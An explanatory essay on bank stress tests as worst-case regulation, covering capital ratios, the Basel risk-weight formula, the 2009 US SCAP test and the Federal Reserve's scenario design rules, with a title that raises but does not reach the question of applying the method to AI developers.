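# Bank stress tests as worst-case regulation, and whether the method could govern AI developers

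## Bank capital and the idea of a survival test

A bank stress test estimates what would happen to a bank in a hypothetical disaster, usually a deep recession with falling house and share prices. The tester specifies the recession, estimates the losses it would cause, and checks whether the bank would have enough capital, meaning its owners' money, left to keep operating. Since 2009 supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, have run such tests on the largest banks, and in the United States the result now directly affects how much capital each of those banks must hold. Whether the same approach could govern companies that develop advanced AI is an open question, and the answer depends on how the banking version works and how well it has worked.

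### One bank's balance sheet

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Suppose a bank has lent $100bn to companies, using $88bn from depositors and other creditors, whom it must repay in full, and $12bn from shareholders, whom it need not repay. If borrowers default and the bank loses $5bn, its loans are worth $95bn, its debts are still $88bn, and the shareholders' stake falls to $7bn. Depositors lose nothing. Only a loss above $12bn would leave the bank owing more than it owns. The bank has lent out the $12bn along with the rest, so although bankers talk of "holding" capital, it is not cash set aside.

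A bank with riskier assets needs more capital, so regulators multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, gives examples of these weights, including 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most first mortgages on homes and 100% for most loans to companies. The example bank's loans all carry the 100% weight, so its risk-weighted assets are also $100bn. Its $12bn is common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, the highest-quality kind, which consists mainly of common shares and retained profits. Dividing this capital by the risk-weighted assets gives a CET1 ratio of 12%. If the bank swapped $40bn of its company loans for home mortgages, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $80bn and its ratio would rise to 15% without any new capital.

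US banks must keep a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5%. Most need another 2.5 percentage points to pay dividends freely, and the largest banks need more. The leverage ratio, a separate requirement, is a slightly broader measure of capital divided by total assets, without risk weights.

### Why a bank's failure is a public matter

Bank capital is regulated mainly because a bank's failure can hurt people other than its shareholders. Depositors can ask for their money today, while the bank's borrowers may not repay for years. In *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, Geithner (2019), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the crisis began, traces the fragility of banks to this mismatch. If enough depositors withdraw their money because they fear losing it, the bank cannot call in its loans fast enough to pay them, so the fear itself can cause the bank to fail.

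Trouble also spreads from bank to bank. In the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, pointed out that nobody could have foreseen the full effects of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers without a map of the entire financial network. Neither the authorities nor any single firm had such a map.

The wider economy can suffer even if the bank survives. After its $5bn loss, the example bank has $7bn of capital, which at a ratio of 12% supports only about $58bn of company loans. It can raise capital from new shareholders, accept a lower ratio, or lend less. When many banks lend less during a recession, they deepen it.

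Governments respond with deposit insurance, emergency central bank loans and, in 2008, direct injections of public money. Geithner acknowledges that regulators assume this safety net exists when they set capital rules, because a rule strict enough to exclude any risk of failure would also stop banks from turning deposits into loans. But the prospect of rescue gives banks less reason to prepare. Haldane recalled a seminar some years before the crisis where officials asked bankers why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that they had no incentive to run severe ones, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway. This weak incentive is a large part of the case for having the supervisor, rather than the bank, choose the stress scenario.

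### Three ways to set a safety standard

The simplest standard is a fixed ratio. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that agrees international rules, adopted one in 1988 in its first accord, now known as Basel I. In a 2012 speech, Haldane and Madouros said the accord was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, and that a banker could compute the ratio with pad and pen. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't show which events the bank could survive.

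A second approach starts from a tolerable chance of failure and works back to the capital. The 2004 revision, Basel II, let large banks do this for loan losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), gives the target as 99.9% over one year, meaning that losses should exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years. (Capital here includes weaker kinds than CET1.) Leaving out an adjustment for loans longer than a year, the calculation has two steps:

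bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

capital per dollar lent = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD)

PD is the share of borrowers who default in an average year, and LGD is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank never recovers. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy. N is the cumulative form of the normal distribution, or bell curve, and G is the inverse of N. Suppose a bank has $100bn of one-year loans to large companies, with 1% defaulting in an average year and 45% lost on each default. The Committee's rule puts R at about 0.19, which gives a bad-year default rate of about 14% and a loss of $6.3bn. The bank should cover the average year's $0.45bn out of income and provisions, which leaves about $5.9bn for capital. The capital figure depends on PD, LGD, R and the bell curve being right, and the Committee said it had set the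 confidence level high partly to allow for errors in the estimates.

The third approach specifies a disaster and requires the bank to survive it. In *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, Tarullo (2024), who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, explains the difference with home loans. Regulators base the risk weight on a mortgage on losses over some past period. A stress test can instead assume a perhaps unusual but plausible nationwide fall in house prices and estimate what the same mortgages would lose. This doesn't require an estimate of how probable the fall is, only a judgment that it is worth preparing for.

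### Why the ratios gave little warning in 2007

Before the crisis, regulators relied heavily on one number, the risk-weighted capital ratio, according to Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) on a Bank of England staff blog. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) checked how well the ratio had separated banks that were about to fail from the rest. They studied 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all those with more than $100bn of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 42 failed or needed large-scale rescue by the end of 2009.

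| Median at the end of 2006 | Banks that failed | Banks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% |
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% |

The typical failing bank had almost twice the 4% that US rules then required for this kind of capital, and its ratio was within half a percentage point of the typical survivor's. Using an earlier version of the same data, Haldane and Madouros found that the difference in risk-weighted ratios was not statistically significant. The cruder leverage ratio distinguished failing banks from survivors better, but it was far from infallible. Wachovia, a US bank with large exposures to risky mortgages, had a comfortable leverage ratio of 5.6%.

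Risk weights can still be informative. Among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, Haldane and Madouros found the reverse, that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio added little. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, also found the leverage ratio to be the better predictor only for large banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that, for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was better when it was high. The risk-weighted ratio was therefore the weaker predictor when a crisis is near and a safety standard matters most.

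One reason for the failure is that the weights were backward-looking. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of highly rated mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from pools of home loans. Banks bought them because they offered a better return than other assets with the same weight, and the losses were far larger than the weight implied. The other reason is that a ratio built from this year's accounts will look strongest at the top of a boom. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, describe a "paradox of financial instability", in which profits are high, defaults are few and asset prices are strong just when risk is greatest.

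The table does not test the 99.9% standard, because banks were still reporting on the Basel I basis in 2006. The evidence against the probability approach comes from the banks' own risk models, which worked in a similar way. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculated that under a bell curve, even a 7.26-standard-deviation daily loss should occur about once in the lifetime of the universe. He blamed the models' failure on their data, which came largely from an unusually calm decade. British regulators asked banks to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. UK economic growth in the worst of the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year outcome over the much longer historical record was −3.8%.

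Aikman and colleagues ran the Basel II formula on simulated corporate loans and found the same weakness. The formula needed roughly 20 years of data before losses exceeded capital as rarely as intended. With only five years, required capital fell after quiet periods and jumped after bad ones. Their simulation left out the minimum default rate that the real rules impose. Including it would have improved the results, and for the riskiest loans the formula performed better than the simple weights. The method can therefore work when data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but large banks in 2007 had neither.

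### The four parts of a stress test

A stress test that serves as regulation needs a scenario, a model, a hurdle and a consequence. The scenario is a hypothetical course of events, such as a given unemployment rate and a given fall in house prices. The model estimates the losses and income those events would produce for a particular bank. The hurdle is the minimum capital ratio that the bank must keep throughout the scenario. The consequence is what the bank has to do if it falls short.

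Suppose the scenario is a severe recession, and the model projects that the example bank would lose $8bn after counting its income. Its CET1 capital falls from $12bn to $4bn and, if risk-weighted assets stay at $100bn, its ratio falls from 12% to 4%. The bank is $0.5bn short of the capital it needs to meet a 4.5% hurdle. The supervisor can make it raise that sum from investors or stop paying dividends until it has built up the difference.

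Banks and international bodies were running stress tests long before 2009. Banks used them internally, mostly on their trading positions, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began applying them to whole countries after the emerging-market crises of the late 1990s. These tests had a poor record. On 19 August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient; its three largest banks collapsed that October. Borio and colleagues knew of no test of a whole banking system that had detected the build-up of risk before the crisis. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple tests with what happened in a large sample of past banking crises, and found that the great majority of scenarios drawn from history were too mild unless the economy was already weak. Specifying a scenario therefore does not by itself protect banks. The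 Federal Reserve's test of early 2009 differed from the earlier tests because banks that fell short had to obtain the missing capital.

### Expected value and maximin

Two general rules for deciding when the outcome is unknown underlie the choice of standard. The first is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The second, called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

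The expected-value rule and maximin can lead to different choices. Suppose the example bank must choose between two sets of loans. The bold set earns $2bn in an ordinary year and loses $10bn in a severe recession, while the cautious set earns $1bn and loses $3bn. If the chance of a severe recession is 5%, the bold loans have an expected value of $1.4bn and the cautious ones $0.8bn, so the expected-value rule selects the bold loans. Maximin selects the cautious loans because losing $3bn is better than losing $10bn. The expected-value rule would also select the cautious loans if the chance of a severe recession rose above one in eight, whereas maximin selects them however small that chance is.

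Calculating expected value thus requires probabilities, which are hard to estimate for financial crises. Maximin requires only a list of outcomes, but a single outcome on that list can determine the answer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision considered the worst case imaginable, in which a bank loses its whole loan book in a year, and judged it so unlikely that holding capital against it would be wasteful. If that case is included, the bold and the cautious loans both have a worst outcome of −$100bn, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

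## The 2009 US test, from scenario to capital shortfall

By early 2009 the US government had put public money into most of the country's largest banks, but investors still doubted that the banks could withstand the recession. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be. Regulators designed the programme, known as SCAP, to reduce this uncertainty. Between late February and early May, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators tested all 19 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with more than $100bn of assets. These 19 companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

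### Two scenarios and their odds

The regulators specified two scenarios for the economy. The baseline used the average of three published sets of private forecasts for growth and unemployment. The "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
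| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The regulators estimated the probability of their scenario, although a stress test does not need one. The Federal Reserve's design paper of 24 April, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), puts the chance of unemployment in 2010 being at least as high as in the scenario at roughly 10%, based on forecasters' errors since the late 1970s. The forecasters' stated uncertainty implied about 15%. The paper describes the scenario as severe but plausible, and explicitly not as a worst case. Many observers thought it too mild, and it became less extreme relative to forecasts during the test, as the average unemployment rate forecasters expected for 2010 rose from 8.8% in February to 9.3% by late April.

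### From the scenario to losses

To turn the scenarios into losses, the regulators gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan. The loss rate was the share of those loans that a bank would lose over 2009 and 2010. The regulators based the ranges on past losses at large banks and on statistical models that link defaults to conditions such as house prices and unemployment. For credit cards the range was 12–17% in the baseline and 18–20% in the more adverse scenario, so a bank with $100bn of card loans could expect to lose up to $20bn. Each bank submitted its own estimates in March and could go outside the ranges if it had evidence to support them.

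A bank that reported low losses would need less new capital, so the supervisors checked each bank's estimates. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts looked for missing information and optimistic assumptions, and changed loss rates where they disagreed with the bank. They also collected standardized data on each bank's mortgages, including borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, and ran every bank's data through the same models. Where the supervisors forecast lower revenue than the bank did, they used their own forecast. The five banks with more than $100bn of trading assets also had to assume a repeat of the market movements of the second half of 2008.

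The results paper of 7 May, also called the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), gives the final estimates for the more adverse scenario:

| Two-year loss rate | Range given to banks | Final estimate, all 19 banks | Final estimate, Bank of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 7–8.5% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Second mortgages | 12–16% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| Commercial and industrial loans | 5–8% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
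| Commercial property loans | 9–12% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Credit cards | 18–20% | 22.5% | 23.5% |

The averages hide large differences between banks. On first mortgages, for example, the estimates ran from 3.4% at KeyCorp to 11.9% at Wells Fargo.

The projected loss across all types of loan was 9.1%. US commercial banks had not lost that much in any two years since 1921, including the worst of the Great Depression, when the rate peaked at 8.75%. Yet unemployment in the scenario was only about 10%, far below Depression levels. In interviews for GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, some bank officials said they thought the loss rates fit a worse economy than the one in the scenario, and nearly all agreed that the loss rates were the better guide to how strict the test was. A scenario that looks mild can therefore produce a demanding test if the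 loss model is harsh enough.

### The hurdles and the shortfall

The banks had to clear two hurdles at the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, which includes common equity and some preferred shares, had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. (Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend and absorb losses only after common shares.) Tier 1 common capital, a forerunner of CET1 that excludes preferred shares, had to be at least 4%. Bernanke explained that 6% was already the threshold for calling a bank "well capitalized". The 4% hurdle reflected a long-standing supervisory principle that common equity should make up most of tier 1 capital, and investors were also watching common equity closely.

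Bank of America had the largest shortfall. It began with $74.5bn of tier 1 common capital, or 4.6% of its $1,634bn of risk-weighted assets. Supervisors projected losses of $136.6bn, of which the bank had already recognised $13.3bn by marking down loans it acquired in mergers. It could also expect $74.5bn (coincidentally the same as its starting capital) from two years of income, after any additions to its loan-loss allowance. The remaining $48.8bn of losses would reduce its capital to $25.7bn, or 1.6% of risk-weighted assets. A 4% ratio required $65.4bn, so on this simple calculation the bank was $39.7bn short.

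The official figure was $46.5bn. Supervisors also increased the shortfall by deducting dividends on preferred shares and counting assets that a new accounting rule would soon bring onto the balance sheet. They reduced it by allowing some tax relief on the losses. The bank's published results do not show these items separately. The $46.5bn was based on the bank's position at the end of 2008. Steps it had since taken to raise capital, together with its first-quarter results, reduced the need by $10.9bn, and a guarantee on some of its assets reduced it by another $1.8bn, leaving the $33.9bn that supervisors announced.

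The 19 banks' projected losses totaled $599bn. Earlier markdowns covered $64bn of this and income covered $363bn, which left $172bn to come out of capital before tax. The banks had $837bn of tier 1 capital, so as a group they could absorb the losses. But less than half of that capital was common equity, and some banks had very little. Nine banks met both capital thresholds. The other ten were short by a combined $185bn, nearly all of it in common equity.

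Citigroup accounted for half of that sum. Its tier 1 ratio was a comfortable 11.9%, but its tier 1 common ratio was only 2.3%, and on end-2008 figures it needed $92.6bn. By May it needed only $5.5bn, mostly because it had arranged to exchange preferred shares for common ones, which was worth $58.1bn. This exchange alone explains more than half of the fall in the total from $185bn to the $74.6bn still to be raised. It brought in no new money, but it meant that investors who had expected a fixed dividend would now share in losses from the start.

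### What happened to the banks and the economy

The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The day after the results, Wells Fargo raised $8.6bn from investors and Morgan Stanley raised $8bn. At the deadline on 9 November, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had met their targets. The ten banks had issued $39bn of new shares and similar securities, converted $23bn of preferred shares into common equity, and gained $9bn by selling businesses and other assets. Across all 19 banks, the tier 1 common ratio rose from 5.3% at the end of 2008 to 8.3% a year later.

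The exception was GMAC, a car-loan company that had recently become a bank holding company. It needed $11.5bn and could not raise enough privately. Supervisors reduced its requirement by $1.8bn because the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler had cost it less than they had feared, and on 30 December the Treasury supplied the last $3.8bn from a programme for the car industry.

The recession was about as bad as the scenario for jobs but much milder for house prices. According to GAO, unemployment was 10.0% at the end of 2009, slightly above the scenario's 9.7%. House prices fell by about 2% over the year, compared with more than 20% in the scenario. The 19 banks lost $141bn on loans in 2009, 38% below half of the two-year projection, though halving the projection is a crude method because losses rarely arrive evenly. Supervisors had projected that the five large trading banks would lose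 about $50bn a year on their trading positions, but the banks gained $57bn as markets recovered.

The banks' survival therefore does not show that their capital buffers were the right size, because the fall in house prices that the buffers were meant to cover never came. The figures do offer a rough check on the loss model. Losses on first mortgages, which depend heavily on house prices, were 62% below half the projection. Credit card losses, which depend more on unemployment, were only 23% below half their projection. One would expect this from a model that was broadly right about what drives losses and perhaps somewhat too severe.

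The test's results for GMAC were more mixed. GMAC had the largest shortfall of any bank in the test relative to its size, and it was the only one that could not find private investors, so the supervisors had correctly identified the weakest bank. But they underestimated its mortgage losses. They projected that it would lose $2bn on first mortgages over the test's two years, and it lost $2.4bn in 2009 alone. That may be partly because the company chose to recognise some later losses early.

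### Why the test needed a backstop

The supervisors could tell the public that Bank of America was $33.9bn short because the Treasury had promised to cover any gap that investors would not. Without that promise, depositors and other lenders might have rushed to withdraw their money, investors would have hesitated to buy new shares, and the announcement itself could have caused the bank to fail. A supervisor who foresees this is tempted to choose a milder scenario or accept the bank's own optimistic estimates. If public money is available, a shortfall mainly hurts the existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks when the bank issues new shares. Lenders then have less reason to withdraw their money, so the supervisor has less reason to understate the shortfall.

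The promise took the form of the Capital Assistance Program, whose terms Ross, Rhee and Metrick describe in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*. A bank that could not raise enough private capital within six months could sell the Treasury preferred shares paying a 9% dividend. With its regulator's approval, the bank could later convert them into common shares at a 10% discount to its share price of 9 February 2009. The Treasury designed the terms to encourage banks to replace its money with private capital as soon as they could. No bank applied, and the programme closed on its November deadline.

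Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Federal Reserve governor, said in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the Treasury's backstop played a big role in the test's success. He added that the prospect of spending public money made it doubly important for the test to be rigorous and open. GAO reported a warning from outside observers that publishing such results without federal capital behind them could start runs on the weaker banks. The backstop did not guarantee an honest test, however, because the regulators wanted the results to restore confidence and so had a reason to avoid very bad news.

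### The test or the guarantees

Confidence in the banks returned. GAO found that the average yearly cost of insuring the debt of 12 tested banks against default fell from 6.1% of the amount insured at the start of March 2009 to 2.5% at the start of June. Bernanke and Barr both saw the test as a way to restore confidence by giving investors credible information about losses.

The rival explanation is that investors concluded the government would not let any of the 19 banks fail. The Treasury already held $216bn of preferred shares in them, and other agencies had guaranteed bank debt and lent freely. According to a government report cited by Ross and colleagues, some people saw the $100bn threshold as defining an official list of banks too big to fail. In 2009 the rating agency Moody's upgraded debt issued by the six largest US banks because it thought government support very likely, and Standard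 & Poor's said it would have rated Citigroup four notches lower without government help. This explanation is consistent with the fact that nobody used the Capital Assistance Program, since a guarantee can calm lenders without anyone drawing on it.

The timing does not fit either explanation neatly. The public money and guarantees of autumn 2008 were not enough by themselves. GAO's figures imply that the average share price of the 18 listed banks in the test fell by 58% between the start of November and the start of March. But by the start of May, before the supervisors had published any bank's results, the average had risen 54% from its March level, and the cost of default insurance had fallen by almost a third. Investors may have been anticipating good results, or responding to the Treasury's new promise, whose terms came out on 25 February. The Federal Reserve was also stimulating the economy.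 Money and Banking, an economics blog, jointly credits this stimulus, the public capital and the test.

Differences between banks could provide better evidence. If investors learned something new from the published estimates, each bank's share price should have moved according to how its shortfall compared with what they had expected, and stock-market studies have looked for this. If government protection mattered instead, bank debt should have recovered more than bank shares, because a rescue protects lenders but can leave shareholders with little. The $39bn of new shares and similar securities is some evidence for the test, since most of the buyers were private investors risking their own money, but it is not decisive, because shares are also worth more when the government will not let the bank fail. Comparing the 19 banks with slightly smaller ones would not settle the question, because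 the test and the supposed protection had the same $100bn cutoff.

No comparison within the United States can show what the test would have done without public money, because all but one of the 19 banks had already received some and all could ask for more. The episode shows at most that public money alone had not stopped the panic by March 2009, and that a test backed by more public money probably helped stop it.

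## How supervisors choose the scenario

In 2009, regulators wrote their scenario for one emergency. The Federal Reserve now writes a new scenario every year, in good times and bad, following the published rules in its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing*. The Federal Reserve's Board revised the statement in September 2026.

The Federal Reserve calls its hypothetical deep recession the severely adverse scenario. It consists of quarterly paths for 28 variables, covering just over three years. Sixteen describe the US economy, and the other twelve cover growth, inflation and exchange rates in the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia. The Board models the scenario on severe US recessions since the Second World War. It considered choosing a scenario by its probability instead, such as one at the edge of the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes, but those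 probabilities depend heavily on the model used to estimate them. Using past recessions also guarantees that the scenario contains a recession of a known depth.

### Unemployment and house prices

The Board sets unemployment first, because it considers the unemployment rate the best single indicator of a bad economy. The rate must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, and if that does not bring it to 10%, the Board will in most cases raise it to at least 10%:

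peak = the larger of 10% and (starting rate + 3 to 5 points)

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) started from an unemployment rate of 4.5% at the end of 2025. Even a 5-point rise would have reached only 9.5%, so the 10% minimum applied, making the peak 10% and the rise 5.5 points. That is a larger increase than in any post-war US recession except the pandemic. Unemployment rose by 5.1 points during and after the recession that began in 2007.

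The peak has to come six to eight quarters into the scenario, and in 2026 the Board chose the seventh. Most of the rise comes early, which leaves banks less time to adapt. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that led to the new rules, gives a formula for the path. With the peak in quarter T, the rate after t quarters is

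starting rate + rise × (2t/T − t²/T²)

With the 2026 figures, unemployment reaches about 6.0% after one quarter and 9.0% after a year.

House prices need their own rule because they do not reliably fall in recessions, so a scenario copied from a typical recession would understate the danger. The proposal cites Texas in the 1980s and New England and California in the early 1990s, where regional housing slumps led to regional banking crises. House prices also tend to rise over the decades, which makes it hard to say what level is high, so the Board divides a house price index by disposable income per person. In the scenario, this ratio must fall by at least 25%, or to its early 2012 low if that is lower.

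In the 2026 scenario, house prices fall by 30%. Incomes change fairly little, so a 25% fall in the ratio of house prices to incomes would have required prices to fall by only about 25%. The 30% figure evidently comes from the ratio's 2012 low instead.

### Why a fixed peak is harsher in good times

The 10% minimum makes the shock larger when unemployment starts low:

| Unemployment at the start | Rise in the scenario | Peak |
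|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (2024 test) | 6.3 points | 10% |
| 4.5% (2026 test) | 5.5 points | 10% |
| 6% (hypothetical) | 4–5 points | 10–11% |
| 8% (hypothetical) | 3–5 points | 11–13% |

The first row comes from the Federal Reserve's *2024 Stress Test Scenarios* (2024). The last two rows apply the rule to starting points that recent tests have not had.

A rule of this kind is called countercyclical because it works against the economy's ups and downs. Banks can build up capital most easily in a boom. A harsher test in a recession would require more capital just as losses were using it up, and banks might lend less in response. Suppose the example bank with $12bn of capital loses $1bn for every point by which unemployment rises. The scenario would cost it $6.3bn if unemployment started at 3.7%, but as little as $3bn if it started at 8%. The actual difference would be smaller, because real losses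 also depend on the level of unemployment, which peaks higher in the second case.

The Board can strengthen the effect by choosing within the range of 3 to 5 points. It expects to choose a rise of about 4 points in most cases, more when risks have built up over a long expansion, and less early in a recovery. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) made explicit that the rise could be less than 4 points in some conditions. The Board aims only to keep the test from making the financial cycle worse, and the 2025 proposal says that the scenarios are not meant as an explicit offset to the cycle.

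Unemployment is also an imperfect measure of how much risk has built up. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the starting unemployment rate rose from 3.7% to 4.5%, which made the unemployment shock smaller. US share prices rose by about 41% over the same two years. The unemployment rule alone would have produced a milder test in 2026, even though someone worried about an overheated stock market would have wanted a harsher one.

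### The rest of the recession

Until 2026 only unemployment and house prices had numerical guides. For the other variables the Board relied on models and a good deal of judgment. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to adopt the new rules, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules add guides for share prices, commercial property, bond yields, market volatility and foreign economies. The 2026 scenario came out before the vote, but the Board had designed it to fit the proposed guides, so it shows how they work.

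| Variable | Guide | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall 40–60%, depending on the past year | Fall 58% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30–45% | Fall 39% |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds over 10-year Treasuries | Rises to 5–6 points | Rises to 5.7 points |
| VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility | Rises to 65–75% | Rises to 72% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | Falls 1–3 points | Falls 1.8 points, to 2.3% |
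| 5-year Treasury yield | Falls 1.5–3.5 points | Falls 2.4 points, to 1.3% |

(BBB is a rating for corporate bonds of middling quality. The guides also have minimum changes or limits for unusual starting points.)

The guide for share prices has its own countercyclical formula, which responds only to the latest year of a boom. The Board starts with a fall of 50% and adds half of the past year's rise, up to 10 percentage points. Share prices rose by 16% in 2025, so the scenario has them fall by 50 + 8 = 58%. If they had fallen by 16% in 2025, the scenario's fall would have been 42%.

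Where the guides left a choice, the Board mostly picked values near the harsher third of the range, citing the rise in asset prices and the unusually small extra yield investors demanded on corporate bonds. It chose falls in Treasury yields that were a little below the middle of each range, similar to those between 2007 and 2009. "Harsher" has no clear meaning for these yields, because a fall raises the value of a bank's bonds but can reduce its interest income.

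The remaining US variables have to be consistent with the unemployment path. If output kept growing while unemployment doubled, the test would project a bank's income and its losses under inconsistent economic conditions. The Federal Reserve therefore puts the unemployment path into a small model of the economy. The model uses Okun's law, an observed link between unemployment and output, to project a 4.6% fall in GDP. It uses the Phillips curve, which links a weak economy to low inflation, to project a fall in inflation from 2.8% to 1%. It then projects a fall in the three-month Treasury rate from 3.7% to 0.1% using the Taylor rule, a formula for how a central bank responds to economic weakness and inflation. For earlier scenarios, staff used a similar model and adjusted the results by judgment.

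Foreign economies need separate treatment because a US recession does not usually come with equally deep recessions abroad. The Board used the financial crisis as its guide. In the scenario, GDP in the euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan is about 7.5% below the baseline forecast by the end of 2026. In early 2009, it was below the IMF's April 2008 forecast by roughly the same percentage.

The Board decided against replacing the ranges with single fixed values, although these would have been simpler and more predictable. It thought a value at the harsh end could be too severe for an economy already in trouble, while one in the middle might not be credible when risks were high. It also rejected wider ranges because they would make the scenario harder for banks to anticipate. The Board can still go outside the ranges to test for a particular danger, such as one inflated asset price, but it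 expects to explain the choice when it publishes the draft scenario for comment.

### Extra shocks for trading banks

A two-year recession is a poor test of a trading desk, which can lose billions in a week. So in the 2026 test, the eight of the 32 banks with large trading operations also faced a global market shock, a long list of sudden changes in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and other market prices. The Federal Reserve applied these changes to the positions each bank held on 17 October 2025 and counted the whole loss in the first quarter of the scenario. The size of each change depends partly on how long a bank is given to sell or hedge under stress, which is about a month for government bonds and three months for harder-to-sell securities. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the 2025 proposal cut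 the number of modelled prices and rates from more than 20,000 to about 2,300.

The market shock can contradict the recession scenario it accompanies. The 2026 shock resembled the oil crisis of the 1970s, in that investors expected high inflation and both Treasury yields and commodity prices rose. In the recession scenario, inflation and Treasury yields fell. The Board accepts this inconsistency because the market shock represents a sudden panic and the recession represents the slower damage that follows.

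Ten banks also had to assume that their largest counterparty defaulted. A counterparty is the party on the other side of a bank's derivatives contracts or securities loans. The ten were the eight trading banks plus Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which hold assets on behalf of other investors. Each bank revalues its contracts and collateral using the market shock, then finds the counterparty whose default would cost it the most, so the defaulting firm can differ from bank to bank. The rule excludes the US government, highly rated foreign governments, the main clearing houses and some international bodies.

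The September 2026 rules add a second market shock. Under the codified policy statement, the Board expects to run both shocks on the same date and count whichever causes each bank the larger dollar loss. Suppose one bank would lose $6bn if interest rates jumped and gain $2bn if they plunged, while another bank had the reverse positions. A single shock with rising rates would make the first bank look risky and the second look safe. With one shock in each direction, the test would count a $6bn loss for each bank.

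The second shock should also make results depend less on the year. Treasury yields fell in the 2025 market shock and rose in the 2026 one, so a bank with unchanged positions could have gone from a gain on its bonds to a loss. The Board says two shocks will capture more risks. A bank also has less to gain from arranging its positions to suit one expected shock. The test still has only one recession scenario, which drives losses on ordinary loans at all 32 banks.

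### Did the interest-rate path soften the 2026 result?

Changing one variable by a few tenths of a percentage point can affect the results as much as the headline unemployment figure does. One claim about the 2026 test is that its interest rates made the banks look stronger. Three-month Treasury rates reached the same low as in the 2025 scenario, but five- and ten-year yields fell by less. Banks pay short-term rates on much of their funding and earn longer-term rates on many of their loans and bonds, so this combination should help their income.

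The Federal Reserve (2026), in its account of the June results, confirms that higher rates in the scenario raised projected net interest income, which is what a bank earns in interest minus what it pays. It adds that the projections also rose because the banks' actual net interest income had grown, largely from increased lending, and the model projects stronger income under stress for banks that have recently earned more.

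Existing bonds gain value when yields fall. Because yields fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, banks that record their bonds at market prices should have had smaller gains. The trade publication Markets Media reported that two of the three main factors in the 2026 results made the fall in capital larger than the year before. The claim is right about interest income, but the interest-rate path did not necessarily make the test easier overall. One way to check would be to rerun the 2026 test with the 2025 interest rates and everything else unchanged.

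The size of the fall in rates matters less than the decision to have rates fall at all. A bank might hold $100bn of government bonds that gain 7% in value for every percentage point that yields fall. If it recorded the bonds at market prices, it would gain about $13bn from the 1.8-point fall in the 2026 scenario and lose about the same amount from an equal rise. That loss would exceed all the capital of the example bank. The market shock did include rising yields, but it applied only to the eight trading banks, and mainly to their trading positions.

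### British and European scenarios

The Bank of England's main test in 2025 combined a recession with rising interest rates. In the scenario, UK output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%, while the central bank raised its interest rate to 8% to fight inflation. A bank whose borrowers could afford their payments only at low rates might do well in the American scenario but badly in the British one.

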